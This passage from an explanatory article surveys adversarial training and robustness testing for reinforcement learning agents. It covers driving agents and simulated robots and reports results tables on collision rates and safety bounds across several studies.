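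Most of the successful new opponents exploited variants of the original weakness. Humans found the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one variant to another. Training on known failures had fixed those specific failures but left much of the underlying mistake uncorrected.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough to protect an agent. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The results are most relevant where someone has a reason to make an agent fail. A self-driving car with a similar flaw might go a long time without an accident, because drivers in ordinary traffic are not searching for its weaknesses.

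### Training against an adversary

Robust adversarial training makes the search part of the learning process. In the version introduced by *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a second agent, the adversary, applies forces to the first agent's body or vehicle. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so the goal is

maximise over π the minimum over ν of J(π, ν)

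where J(π, ν) is the expected return of agent π when adversary ν disturbs it. Training alternates between the two. The adversary stays fixed while the agent learns to cope with it, and then the agent stays fixed while the adversary looks for more harmful disturbances. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), other versions let the adversary add noise to the agent's actions or periodically take control.

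The method assumes that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If a real robot is heavier than the simulated one, an agent that has learned to withstand pushes may cope with the extra weight. But the adversary can produce only the disturbances that the designer allows. In the CARL experiments, an agent trained this way still hit the road edge in nearly every round when it drove the widest car.

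The adversary can also be too strong. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary may learn faster than the agent, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. If a crash is unavoidable, the agent learns nothing useful from it. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that training on such scenarios makes driving agents slower and less likely to complete their routes in normal traffic. Minimax-regret training avoids this problem because an agent has no regret in an unsolvable level.

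*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which keeps the adversary realistic in another way. It chooses the path of another vehicle with a probability proportional to

p(path) × exp(−J / τ)

where p(path) is how likely the path is in normal traffic, J is the agent's estimated return if the other vehicle takes it, and τ controls how aggressive the adversary is. With τ close to zero, the adversary always picks the worst path, and the agent learned less well. With a large τ, the method becomes similar to domain randomisation. An intermediate value worked best.

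### Training between a safe region and a doubtful one

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, look for scenarios in which the agent's safety is uncertain:

1. They train an agent with PPO, record 1,000 of its runs and label each run as safe or unsafe.
2. A network compresses the images from these runs into short lists of numbers, so that similar situations lie close together.
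3. Among the compressed situations, they fit two boundaries. The strict one encloses a region from which the agent very probably stays safe, and the generous one also takes in doubtful situations.
4. They identify starting conditions that lead into the zone between the two boundaries and continue the agent's training from there.
5. They calculate new lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run violates the safety rules.

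| Bounds on the probability of a violation | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial training | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| After more ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| After training in the doubtful zone | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

Ant is a simulated four-legged body, and CartPole is the task of balancing a pole on a cart. An existing form of adversarial training came close, with upper bounds of 24% and 19%.

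The guarantee applies with 99.9% confidence to further runs of the same agent if the 1,000 recorded runs are representative of its later use. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, but a distribution shift would violate it. The bounds are about as tight as those from an ordinary test. Counting violations in 1,000 fresh runs would give an interval about 7 percentage points wide at this confidence level, compared with 9 here for Ant and 5 for CartPole. The main benefit is the choice of training scenarios. Even the lower of the two final upper bounds, 15%, would be unacceptable for a dangerous machine.

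### Failures the search did not find

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of environments, and a search finds the causes of half of these failures. If retraining fixes only those causes, the failure rate falls to 1%, but the same search may now find nothing. Repeating that search is therefore a poor test of the retrained agent.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, ran a better test by training driving agents on dangerous scenarios from one generator and testing them on scenarios from another. All the scenarios were altered versions of traffic recorded by Waymo. The three generators were CAT, which already existed; SAGE, which the team built; and one that follows fixed rules.

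| Collision rate after training on | CAT scenarios | Rule-based scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| CAT scenarios | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based scenarios | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| SAGE scenarios | 30.7% | 33.4% |

Training on CAT scenarios lowered the collision rate by 15.6 points on new CAT scenarios but by only 7.2 points on rule-based ones. Training on rule-based scenarios lowered it by 16.8 points on rule-based scenarios and 10.6 points on CAT ones. Roughly half or more of the benefit thus carried over to dangerous scenarios from a different source. The agent trained on SAGE scenarios also had far fewer collisions on both kinds, though it had trained on neither. However, the agent trained on rule-based scenarios, though safer, completed less of its routes than the agent trained only on normal traffic.

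ADV-0's results support the same conclusion. Averaged over six learning algorithms, training with ADV-0 instead of on normal traffic reduced crashes by 22% to 30% in scenarios from three generators that the agents had not trained on. The reduction on ADV-0's own scenarios was 23%, so the benefit seems to have transferred fully. But the agents trained with ADV-0 still crashed in 22% to 27% of the unfamiliar scenarios. The two studies are also not independent, because they share two senior authors, a simulator and the source of the traffic data. In both, the danger came from the behaviour of other traffic, so the training might not have reduced failures with an entirely different cause.

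Tests on driving planners, which learn mainly by imitating recorded driving, gave mixed results. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated dangerous scenes reduced one planner's collision rate on a separate benchmark from 52.7% to 28.2%, but another's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) suggests that the choice of scenes matters. Training on scenes aimed at each planner's own weaknesses cut collisions from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another. Dangerous scenes not aimed at a particular planner lowered the first planner's rate to 19.1% but did not lower the second's, which was 38.8%.

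A repair made in a single environment may not carry over to others at all. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) tested six simulated-robot policies that had been retrained in a scene with a cylindrical obstacle. Three new scenes either added a second obstacle on the robot's usual path, replaced the cylinder with a box, or moved the goal, with only one change per scene. Every policy failed all 100 test episodes in each new scene, although a simple scripted route reached the goal without touching anything.
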